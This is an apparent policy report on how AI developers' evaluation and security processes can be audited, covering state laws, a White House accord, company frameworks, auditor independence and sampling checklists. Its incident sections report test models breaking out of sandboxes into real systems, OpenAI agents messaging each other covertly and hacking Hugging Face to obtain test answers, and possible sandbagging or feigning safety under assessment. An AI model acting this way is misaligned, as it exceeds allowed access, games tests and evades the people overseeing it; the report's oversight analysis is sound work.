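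SB 53 still gives internal audit some legal force, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes, including any voluntary commitments in it. If the framework promises that an internal auditor will check the evaluation process every six months, and no auditor does so for a year, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Unfortunately, this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise only "periodic" checks.

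The same laws have developers report on how they use models inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues set out a common standard for these reports in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. They wanted internal use to get more attention because Anthropic had used Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Their guide is mainly for evaluation and safety teams, so the people who manage the risk would also write the report on it. In California, developers assess themselves but report often, sending a summary to the state's emergency office every three months unless they arrange another schedule.

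According to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. California employees can still sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and can recover their lawyers' fees. This protection could matter for internal auditors, who might lose their jobs for reporting a skipped test. California's law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which seems to include an auditor of model evaluations but perhaps not one who checks access badges.

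Two other California bills concern certifiers and auditors. SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. If developers could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, as did the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom the factories picked and paid. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. A developer's board could have used the register to find out whether an auditor's earlier clients had complained, though registration wouldn't have made the auditor independent.

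### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four "layers of controls and audits". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. The accord fits on one page, and the president called its approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

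Companies first monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior, such as hacking. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. This arrangement resembles the Three Lines Model with an external auditor added.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's commitment to "empower an internal team" that ensures the controls operate as intended "and that any issues are remediated". An internal audit team can follow up on repairs but can't design them. The accord doesn't separate these jobs or require the team to be independent of the people who run the controls. A company could assign both jobs to its safety department and claim to have complied.

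The accord's strongest requirement is that the board committee be independent. The committee hears from the auditors as well as the teams operating the controls, so a manager would find it harder to keep a bad result from the directors. The Wells Fargo case is a reason not to rely on this too much, since that bank's chief auditor also reported to the chair of a board committee.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Involving them is sensible because few other people know how to test these models, but they will also be deciding how strictly others may judge them. The accord also sets no maximum time between checks, so a company that hired an outside evaluator once, in 2026, could still say in 2029 that it had worked with one. The companies could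 agree on a maximum at an early meeting.

According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, the main consequence of ignoring the accord would be embarrassment. A company that falsely told customers it had completed an audit might also face a deception claim, but only for the false statement, not for skipping the audit.

### What the companies have promised

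Developers' frameworks mostly cover who approves a model, not who audits the approval. Companies revise these frameworks often, so anyone relying on one should check its date.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the central role to a Safety Advisory Group of company staff. The group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises senior leaders, who decide whether to release the model. A board committee oversees them. The group may question the evaluation team effectively, but its advice is part of the release decision, so it shouldn't also audit that decision.

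Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, an internal AGI Safety Council reviews the company's implementation of the framework "periodically", with no fixed interval. This is close to a compliance review, but the same council can also approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

Meta's 2025 framework has a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework assigns particular risks to named owners and lets employees report noncompliance anonymously. Anonymous reports are valuable because an employee may know about a skipped test months before an auditor arrives. But they depend on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to report it, so they can't replace a scheduled check.

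Anthropic came closest to a scheduled audit in 2024, when its Responsible Scaling Policy promised that outsiders would review, about once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive, oversaw the policy and approved releases together with the chief executive, so the reviewers had to check that officer's work too. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular public reports on risk, some of which outside experts must review. An expert can judge a report's argument by reading it, but needs access to logs and staff to check whether the tests happened as described.

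Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded and have had internal audit departments for years. A head of audit at either company would already report to a board committee and have the right to see records. But most audit departments were built to check accounts, computer systems and legal compliance, so their auditors may never have examined a test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons. A director could check by asking for the titles of last year's audits.

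The newest promises concern *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to them without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could see much more than a laboratory that receives a finished model two weeks before release. For example, they might notice that a team ran a test five times and reported only the best result. The closest nuclear equivalent is the NRC's resident inspectors, government employees who work at the plants. Even that arrangement failed at Davis-Besse. Embedded evaluators will be in a weaker position than those inspectors if the developer chooses them, pays them and can remove them. The pledges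 will be most useful if someone else controls those decisions and the evaluators can take concerns directly to the board.

### Illinois beside the reactor security rule

Illinois has the strictest of these provisions because it requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor and sets a penalty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is now Public Act 104-0538. The details below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version that the legislature approved before the final text, so a developer should check them against the enacted law.

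The Illinois General Assembly's bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Starting in 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the bill's section on safety frameworks. This audit is external, whereas the reactor rule lets a licensee use its own staff, but the same problems arise under both rules.

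| Question | Illinois, Section 10(d) | Reactor security, 73.55(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is too close to the control? | Specified: anyone inside the company, and any firm with a financial interest in it or in which it has one | Specified: the program's managers and implementers, and anyone not independent of them |
| May auditors check their own past work? | Open, unless professional standards forbid it | Open |
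| Who chooses and pays them? | Partly: the developer, but payment can't depend on the results | Open |
| Must they know the subject? | Specified | Open |
| May they see the records? | Specified, with security restrictions | Open |
| What is the longest interval? | Partly: "annually", with no limit in months | Specified: 24 months for each element |
| Does a risky change bring the audit forward? | Open | Specified: within 12 months of the change |
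| Which managers receive the report? | Open | Specified: the plant manager and corporate management |
| Who else can read it? | Specified: the public and two state offices, with redactions | Partly: NRC inspectors |
| Must someone act on the findings? | Open | Specified: they enter the corrective action program |

Illinois has better rules on auditors' competence and access. Auditors must have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models, and they can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. They must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest.

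The rule on payment only partly protects the auditor's independence. A developer can't pay more for a favorable report, but it can hire another firm the next year after an unfavorable one. An auditor hoping for ten years of fees therefore has a reason to report favorably even without a bonus. The ban on a financial interest may not cover the prospect of future fees, because the bill doesn't define "financial interest." The board could reduce the problem by appointing the auditor for three years at a fixed fee and making it hard for managers to end the contract early.

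The bill leaves unclear whether a consultant who helped write the safety framework could audit compliance with it. It requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which normally bar auditors from reviewing their own work. A developer should still write that ban into the contract, because an engineer hired for a technical audit may never have worked under those standards.

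Because the bill requires audits "annually," almost two years could pass between them, as under the American rules on testing money-laundering controls. The bill also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, but those 30 days don't begin while the report is still in draft. An auditor could close both gaps by agreeing to deliver each report within 12 months of the last.

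The security restrictions could make it hard to judge the audit afterward. Developers may require auditors to work on site and may restrict them from taking notes or from copying or removing material. These are reasonable precautions for model weights or a test involving dangerous biology. But if the auditor keeps no notes, nobody can later establish which test runs they examined. The auditor could instead keep the working papers on the developer's premises, in a locked system that the evaluation team can't open.

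The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The developer receives the assessment, but the bill doesn't say who within the company must see it. If it goes only to the executive who runs the safety program, the directors might not see any version until a redacted one appears on the company's website. The auditor can recommend improvements. The developer has no separate duty to adopt them or explain why it hasn't, but it can still be penalized if it keeps breaking its own framework.

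The fine for a missed audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it would be a much smaller share. The same bill sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about the company's owners and contacts. A large enough daily fine would suit late audits too, because it would give the developer a reason to finish the audit after missing the deadline.

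Under the engrossed bill, Illinois could eventually let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules, but only if that standard required independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The White House accord sets no audit interval, no conflict-of-interest test and no duty to publish, so signing it would almost certainly not excuse a developer from the audit in 2028.

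## Choosing an auditor inside an AI developer and deciding what to check

Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but otherwise AI developers can mostly choose who audits their evaluation and security processes and what those auditors check. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic describes what went wrong in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI does so in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test environments that failed were part of both the evaluation and security processes, because staff used them to measure how dangerous the models were and relied on them to contain the models.

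### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett wants developers to set up a permanent audit team that reports to the board, ideally to its audit committee. The team would start with its head and two full-time auditors, then grow to between three and five people over two years. A written charter would let the team read documents, attend meetings and interview staff, and it could report any refusal to the board.

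Besides checking what managers tell the directors, the team could hear concerns from employees. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could tell the auditors without sending company secrets to an outsider. Schuett also expects good publicity for the first developer to set up such a team. This is a weaker reason to create one, because a company could get the publicity and then ignore the auditors.

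Schuett concedes that little empirical evidence supports these benefits. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but they do not measure whether it prevents disasters. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers should have an internal audit team, but that only measures opinion. He also warns that a team is expensive. Asking one or two employees to do the work part-time would cost far less, but they would also have another job at the company, which he says auditors should avoid.

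Managers may object that audits will delay releases, and Schuett accepts that they could. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit team would still have found flaws in some of the methods, perhaps adding weeks or months. He argues that a delay can be in the company's interest. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

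Most audits need not delay a release, because auditors can check in June how staff tested a model released in May. A release has to wait only if the auditors find a serious problem beforehand and the board or management decides to act on it.

### Models, systems and decisions

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests accurately measure a model's dangerous abilities. At the system level, they check whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live operation. At the governance level, they check whether the right people make decisions with the right information.

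Audits of models cost the most, disrupt releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and stay accurate for longer, but they may not reflect what happens in the technical systems. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known software flaws unrepaired. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three levels, though this costs more in total.

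A developer with a small audit budget should probably audit systems and decisions first, because outsiders already test many models but rarely check whether an alarm reaches the right person or whether a test environment is closed.

The choice of system also matters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors' findings can be accurate for the systems they examined but not for the company as a whole. Auditors might find that the public chatbot is well controlled and never learn of a research model with broader permissions. They might also find strong protections on the public product while the model's stored parameters, or *weights*, are easier to steal. The OpenAI incident was caused mainly by a research model that the company did not intend to release, so an audit limited to public products would have missed it.

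### In-house auditors, outside specialists or both

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do everything, or keep an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues prefer the last arrangement. The chief auditor knows the company, follows up on repairs and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, while the specialists bring skills and some outside credibility. Their ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, put this option at low risk for independence, expertise and cost, and medium risk for information security.

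The arrangement is a sensible answer to the shortage of expertise. Schuett doubts that anybody has every quality he would want in an AI auditor, and suggests training experienced auditors in AI and AI governance experts in audit. Even a team with the right skills would have limited time. In an illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues, an audit of how a developer tests for cyber capabilities takes 100 days and an audit of incident response takes 80. Two auditors who each work 220 days a year could do about four 100-day audits a year. Schuett imagines shorter audits, in which two people work for two to four weeks, or 20 to 40 working days in total. That is enough to follow a few decisions closely but probably not to rerun many tests.

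However, outside specialists help less if they see only what the chief auditor passes on. Gomez and colleagues consider it an advantage that specialists can rely on validated answers while the underlying evidence stays with internal staff. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, worked mainly from the company's responses to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. A reviewer who can spot a bad argument might still miss a false answer without seeing the evidence. The developer should at least let the specialists choose some answers and inspect the evidence behind them on its premises.

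The pool of specialists is also small, and many already work for the teams under audit. Irregular, a security firm, provided the test environments in Anthropic's three incidents. It knows a lot about containment, but if Anthropic's chief auditor hired it to check those environments, it would be reviewing its own work. The chief auditor should therefore ask each firm what else it has sold to the developer.

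Finally, the arrangement depends heavily on the chief auditor. If the chief auditor leaves out an awkward subject, as Wells Fargo's audit department did with sales practices, the specialists will never be asked to check it. The board should approve the list of subjects and ask why any have been removed.

With those safeguards, Gomez and colleagues' preference seems right for a large developer. A small developer may do better to outsource internal audit at first. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed arrangement, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

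### Showing auditors sensitive material

Giving auditors more access increases what they could leak. Gomez and colleagues sort the information by sensitivity. Organization charts and policies are fairly harmless. Detailed procedures could help an attacker get around a control, interviews and incident records can reveal weaknesses, and leaked weights or raw test results could do serious damage. But an auditor who sees only the policies can judge what the company intends, not whether its controls work.

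Some precautions reduce the risk. Generalist auditors might read governance records on ordinary company computers, while technical specialists examine logs and weights in a *clean room*, a closed environment from which they cannot copy anything. The developer can also limit how long specialists have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, read the hidden reasoning of two of its models. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch or influence an outside auditor's tests, because it could then prepare its models for those tests.

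Leaks are a weaker objection to most of the checks below, because an auditor rarely needs the weights themselves. For example, an auditor can check whether two copies of a model are identical by comparing their *digital fingerprints*, short codes that change if the file is altered. If a developer refuses access, Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let outside auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal.

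### What outside auditors add

Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. They do not deny that internal auditors can find faults, but a customer or government official who distrusts a developer has no strong reason to trust a report by its employees. Outside auditors can also raise new doubts in a team whose members agree too easily, and they can compare one developer with another. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI models, so they might benefit if developers bought more audits, though that does not make the argument wrong.

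They propose four levels of outside audit, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Typical work | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks testing one system, with a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of interviews, record checks and repeated tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
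| 3: high | Years of access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including checks of hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

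At level 1, outside auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and can miss gaps between its documents and what staff do. Internal auditors with full access to records and people are well placed to find these gaps. The best use of a small budget for outside auditors may therefore be to have them repeat part of the internal auditors' work, on a sample that the outside auditors choose. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this could give a skeptical reader some reason to trust the rest of the internal auditors' work.

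### Testing six roles for independence

Suppose a developer's board wants audits of its evaluation and security processes. The table applies the reactor security test to six roles and excludes people who would review their own past work.

| Role | Evaluation process | Security process |
|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluations | No | Not if her team runs test environments |
| Head of security | Only if he runs no test environments and shares no boss with the evaluation team | No |
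| Officer who runs the safety framework | No | No, if the framework sets security requirements |
| Internal red team | No, if its results inform release decisions | As specialists only, on controls they did not build and outside their own reporting line |
| Chief auditor who reports to the board | Yes, if pay and past work create no conflict | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator neither ran the tests nor advised on the release | Yes, if the evaluator has the skills and did not help build the controls |

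The head of evaluations may not be independent enough to audit security, even though she understands the models and does not manage the security department. Her team may build or choose the environments in which it runs dangerous tests, and if so, an audit of containment would cover her own decisions. After the July incidents, she would also have a reason to describe any failure as a software problem instead of a management one.

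The officer who runs the safety framework is in a similar position. He may have written the thresholds, advised on the release and reported to the board that everyone followed the rules, so an audit of the framework is partly an audit of his own work. He should still receive the audit report and arrange many of the repairs.

A *red team* attacks a model or system to find its weaknesses. If managers use the results to decide on a release, the red team's work is part of the evaluation process, not an audit of it, even though red team members are often the most skeptical people in the company. Somebody else has to check whether the red team had enough time and whether its worst findings reached the people who made the decision.

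The chief auditor may have a less visible conflict of interest if she owns shares in the company. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million in shares. A finding that delayed an important model and lowered the company's value by 5% would cost her $150,000, half a year's salary. Brundage and colleagues say that the lead auditor from an outside firm should hold no direct stake in the developer. A board should apply the same rule to its chief auditor and pay her in cash. If she already holds shares and the company is private, she may be unable to sell them quickly, so the board should settle what happens to them before it appoints her.

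Excluding every shareholder and recent employee would leave too few experts. Brundage and colleagues would let these people join an outside audit as specialists with a narrow task if they disclose their stakes. The same compromise would work inside a company. For example, an engineer who left the evaluation team four months ago could explain how the logs work while someone else chooses which logs to read.

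An embedded outside evaluator depends on whoever can end the arrangement and may also become involved in the work under audit. An evaluator who helps design a test in March should not audit that test in September.

### Could the developer's own model be the auditor?

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person more than 11 years of full-time work. Some automation is unavoidable, and the developer's own model may be the best tool available. It could group similar runs, find references to outside systems and compare a report with thousands of log entries.

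An AI model should not decide whether the controls over itself or a related model are adequate. The people under audit may train the model, write its instructions and be able to change either, so it fails the independence test much as their deputy would. It may also share blind spots with related models, because similar training can produce similar mistakes. Schuett raises the possibility that a future model might pretend to be safe during an assessment, and a model with that tendency would be a poor judge of related models.

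A more immediate problem is that a model auditing logs has to read large amounts of text by other models, and it might adopt an instruction or excuse it finds there. The OpenAI incident suggests this could happen, because OpenAI said its *agents* (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

An auditor model from another company would reduce the conflict of interest, but the developer would have to send it sensitive logs or run it in a closed environment. It could still have blind spots common to most models. Gomez and colleagues say that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an endless series of tools checking tools. They do not test how well a developer's own model performs as an auditor.

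Auditors can reasonably use the model's warnings as leads, but they should never take a lack of warnings as proof that nothing is wrong. They can plant harmless faults in the logs and count how many the model flags. They should also read a random sample of the runs it cleared. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the model probably missed problems in less than 1% of the runs it cleared. With 141,006 runs, that could still be about 1,400 mistakes, so auditors should test the most important controls directly, whatever the model flags.

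OpenAI used automated monitors to review its agents' past reasoning, and improved those monitors with what it had learned from the incident. That was a good way to investigate, but the results probably overstate how much the same monitors would have caught in May.

### A checklist for the evaluation process

Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues give sample sizes, so the ones below are only starting points. If a fraction *p* of the items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one of them is

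1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A sample of 60 items has about a 95% chance of including a faulty one if 5% of the items are faulty, but only about a 45% chance if 1% are. Where a single fault could be disastrous, auditors should check every item or choose a more direct test.

| Question | Evidence | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff test the version they released? | Fingerprints of the tested and released weights, plus the filters, tools and settings | Every release since the last audit, including models that only staff use |
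| Did they keep failed runs? | The computing system's list of jobs, compared with the evaluation team's archive | Every job for one high-risk test, and 60 random jobs from the others |
| Did they fix the thresholds beforehand? | Dated versions of the test plan, and the time of the first result | Every threshold that influenced a release |
| Does the report match the logs? | Raw logs, grading records and a repeat of the test | Every figure that influenced a release, 60 random graded answers, and one repeated test per release |
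| Who could overrule a result, and did anyone? | Decision records, messages and interviews | Every release and exception, and everyone who objected |

Suppose staff test a model in March, train it further in April and release it under the same name in May. Comparing fingerprints of the weights would reveal the change, but comparing names would not. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model with identical weights can behave differently after release if somebody relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool. The auditor should therefore compare the whole released system with the one tested and ask who judged that any difference was harmless.

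To find missing runs, the auditor has to start with a record that the evaluation team does not control. Suppose the team ran a test five times and got scores of 12, 14, 13, 31 and 15, where a score of 20 requires extra safeguards. The team excluded the 31 as a technical fault and reported an average of 13.5. The exclusion might be correct, but the archive would contain only the other four results. The computing system's list would show all five jobs, and the auditor could ask for the missing run's log and for an explanation written at the time.

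Dated test plans matter for the same reason. If the team had kept the 31 but later raised the limit to 35, the report would look just as reassuring. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Staff can still change a threshold for a good reason, as long as the plan keeps the old number and names the person who approved the new one.

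A report can match the logs and still underestimate what a model can do. Testers might have given the model too little time or poor tools, or it might have performed badly on purpose. Checking for this is the best reason to pay for a specialist, who should repeat at least one test and try harder than the original team did to get a high score.

To find out who could overrule a result, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns. If auditors find no case of the first kind in several years, the models may all have been safe, or the framework may have no influence. The quickest way to find out is to interview people who objected. The auditor should choose them from messages and meeting records, because a manager asked for names might leave out people whose accounts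 would be awkward.

### A checklist for the security process

| Question | Evidence | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Does everyone with access need it? | Access lists, job descriptions and the list of people who have left | Every person and automated account that can reach unreleased weights, and 60 random entries from other lists |
| Do the logs record what happened? | Harmless actions by the auditors, and the entries those actions produced | About 20 actions across the main systems, and a set of logs from six months ago |
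| Do test environments keep models in? | A harmless attempt to reach an outside address that the auditors control, a map of shared services, and a list of disabled safeguards | Every type of environment, including those that contractors run |
| What can contractors reach, and who is responsible for each control? | Contracts, accounts and separate written answers from both companies | Every contractor that hosts tests or can reach weights |
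| What happens after an alarm? | Alarm records, messages and one planted alarm | Every serious alarm, and 60 random ones that staff dismissed |

Access lists should include automated accounts because an AI agent can use one as easily as a person can. For each entry, the auditor should ask what the person or program uses the access for, when the access was last used, and what would stop working without it. A manager who signs the whole list every six months without asking these questions has not really reviewed it.

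In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, routine deletion had removed key records of conversations with a model before investigators could study them. One suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions for 90 days. That might have been too short for Anthropic, whose earliest incident dates to April and came to light on July 24. The remedy would not have covered that incident anyway, because nobody had flagged it.

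The containment test should use the same settings as a real evaluation, with the auditor's harmless program in place of the model. It takes a few minutes per environment, and the environment's owner should not know exactly when it will run. If a type of environment changes, the developer needs to repeat the test before using that type again. The developer's own staff can do this between audits.

To check how alarms are handled, the auditor should start with the first person who noticed something odd and trace whether the information reached someone who could stop the tests. Measuring how quickly staff closed their alarms would miss the most important failure, in which one team records a warning and another never hears of it.

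### Anthropic and the open connection

In Anthropic's three incidents, models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies in Irregular's test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

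Containment and monitoring had both failed. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Neither company noticed the incidents until Anthropic reviewed old runs in July. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed them either.

An audit could almost certainly have found this fault. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from the test environment would have succeeded, and would have needed no knowledge of AI to understand the result. Asking both companies in writing who had closed the internet connection might also have revealed the misunderstanding.

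An audit of the documents would probably have missed it, since both companies believed the environment was closed. Reading a sample of the runs would hardly have helped either. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 60 had about a 1 in 400 chance of including one. An auditor would have had to read more than 15,000 runs for a 50% chance of finding one.

The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while an older one carried on. Anthropic finds this encouraging but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. An auditor should not accept a model's good judgment as a substitute for a closed connection. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to train the models well. That conclusion is a self-assessment until outsiders have checked it. In July the company was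 discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

### OpenAI and the lost warning

The OpenAI incident was harder to prevent. During training and cybersecurity tests, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to find answers to their test questions.

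Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access in late May. When the shared service broke down in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages or did not understand their importance. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The agents were online again by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19.

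An auditor who tried an ordinary connection in June might have concluded that the environments were closed, because the agents got out by exploiting software flaws, some of them previously unknown. No checklist is guaranteed to find such flaws. A map of shared services would have given the auditor a better chance, because it would have shown that supposedly isolated machines depended on a service with internet access. The auditor could then have asked what would happen if a model misused that service.

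The list of disabled safeguards might have been even more useful. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards to measure what the models could do. An auditor who knew nothing about the software flaws could still have asked what replaced the missing protections.

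An audit of alarms in June might also have found the warning from late May, if the team had written it down. The auditor would have asked who else knew about it and who had decided the tests could continue. After the July breakdown, the same questions would have applied to the repair. Staff had fixed the service, but the agents' quick return suggests that nobody had tested whether they could still get out.

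An auditor using the evaluation checklist would have found a different concern. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from this unsolved group. An auditor who read the failed runs could have asked why models kept working for so long on tasks that might be impossible. That question could have led OpenAI to give the agents a way to stop, though it would not have closed the route to the internet.

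OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. Those dates suit a study of how the agents behaved during the attack, but they exclude the warning in May, the handling of the breakdown on July 5 and most of the week in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the management failures. A chief auditor who reported to the board could have examined the whole period, and the board could have set the dates for the outside review.

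Both incidents also show the danger of false comfort. A report in June saying that "test environments are secure" could easily have reassured managers at OpenAI, although Schuett doubts that staff would rely too much on an audit team. The auditor should describe the test instead of giving a general verdict. For example, a report might say that auditors tried to make an ordinary connection from 12 types of environment and failed each time, that they did not test whether a capable model could find another way out, and that two environments run by contractors were unavailable.

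## How often to audit an AI developer's evaluations and security

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. That is five models in 105 days, with at most 39 days between consecutive releases. The dates come from Anthropic documents, including *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). An auditor who reviewed the evaluation process in May 2026 and returned in May 2027 would have examined none of the five before release. The pace did not slow after that, with Haiku 5.5 released in October and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

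Counting releases overstates new risk. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also concludes that Sonnet 5.5 stays below the company's higher danger thresholds, because Opus 5.5 did better on most tests and stays below them too.

This reasoning saves a lot of testing, but it can fail for a particular skill. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences in one part of a biology test. Anthropic noticed this and explained that the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. For each release, an auditor should check that someone made this kind of comparison, which is much less work than auditing the whole evaluation process again.

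### Four options for the interval

Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often a developer updates its audit plan from how often it audits each subject in the plan. Updating the plan takes few resources beyond the chief auditor's time. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic updates the minimum for a leading AI developer.

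Their example is Anthropic's reporting on hackers who used its models. In August 2025 humans were still closely directing the attacks, but by November the company had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer might have given such attacks too low a priority.

Gomez and colleagues compare four options for when to audit. Yearly audits are the professional norm for high-risk subjects, while lower-risk ones may wait two or three years. Staff can plan around yearly audits, but the findings may be out of date within months at a company whose models and teams change quickly. Gomez and colleagues would therefore use yearly audits mainly for governance and stable technical systems.

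Audits every three or six months are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one can take weeks of preparation, interviews and writing. Gomez and colleagues would reserve audits this frequent for tests of models, the fastest-changing systems and the period after a serious incident, when repeated audits can confirm that a repair still works before the developer releases anything else.

An *ad hoc review* is an unscheduled audit of a new problem. It takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty than a full audit. Even the shortest review would have been too long at Anthropic, where the first four of the five models each had a successor within six weeks.

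The fourth option is continuous auditing by software. It finds problems fastest but is the most technically demanding and least mature option. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining yearly audits, more frequent audits of a few subjects, and automation where it saves staff time. This seems right, but they leave the exact deadlines and triggers to the developer.

### Whether governance changes slowly

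Auditing governance only once a year suits Anthropic poorly, because the case for doing so assumes that decision rights and oversight bodies rarely change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8, so the company had five versions of its main safety policy in 134 days.

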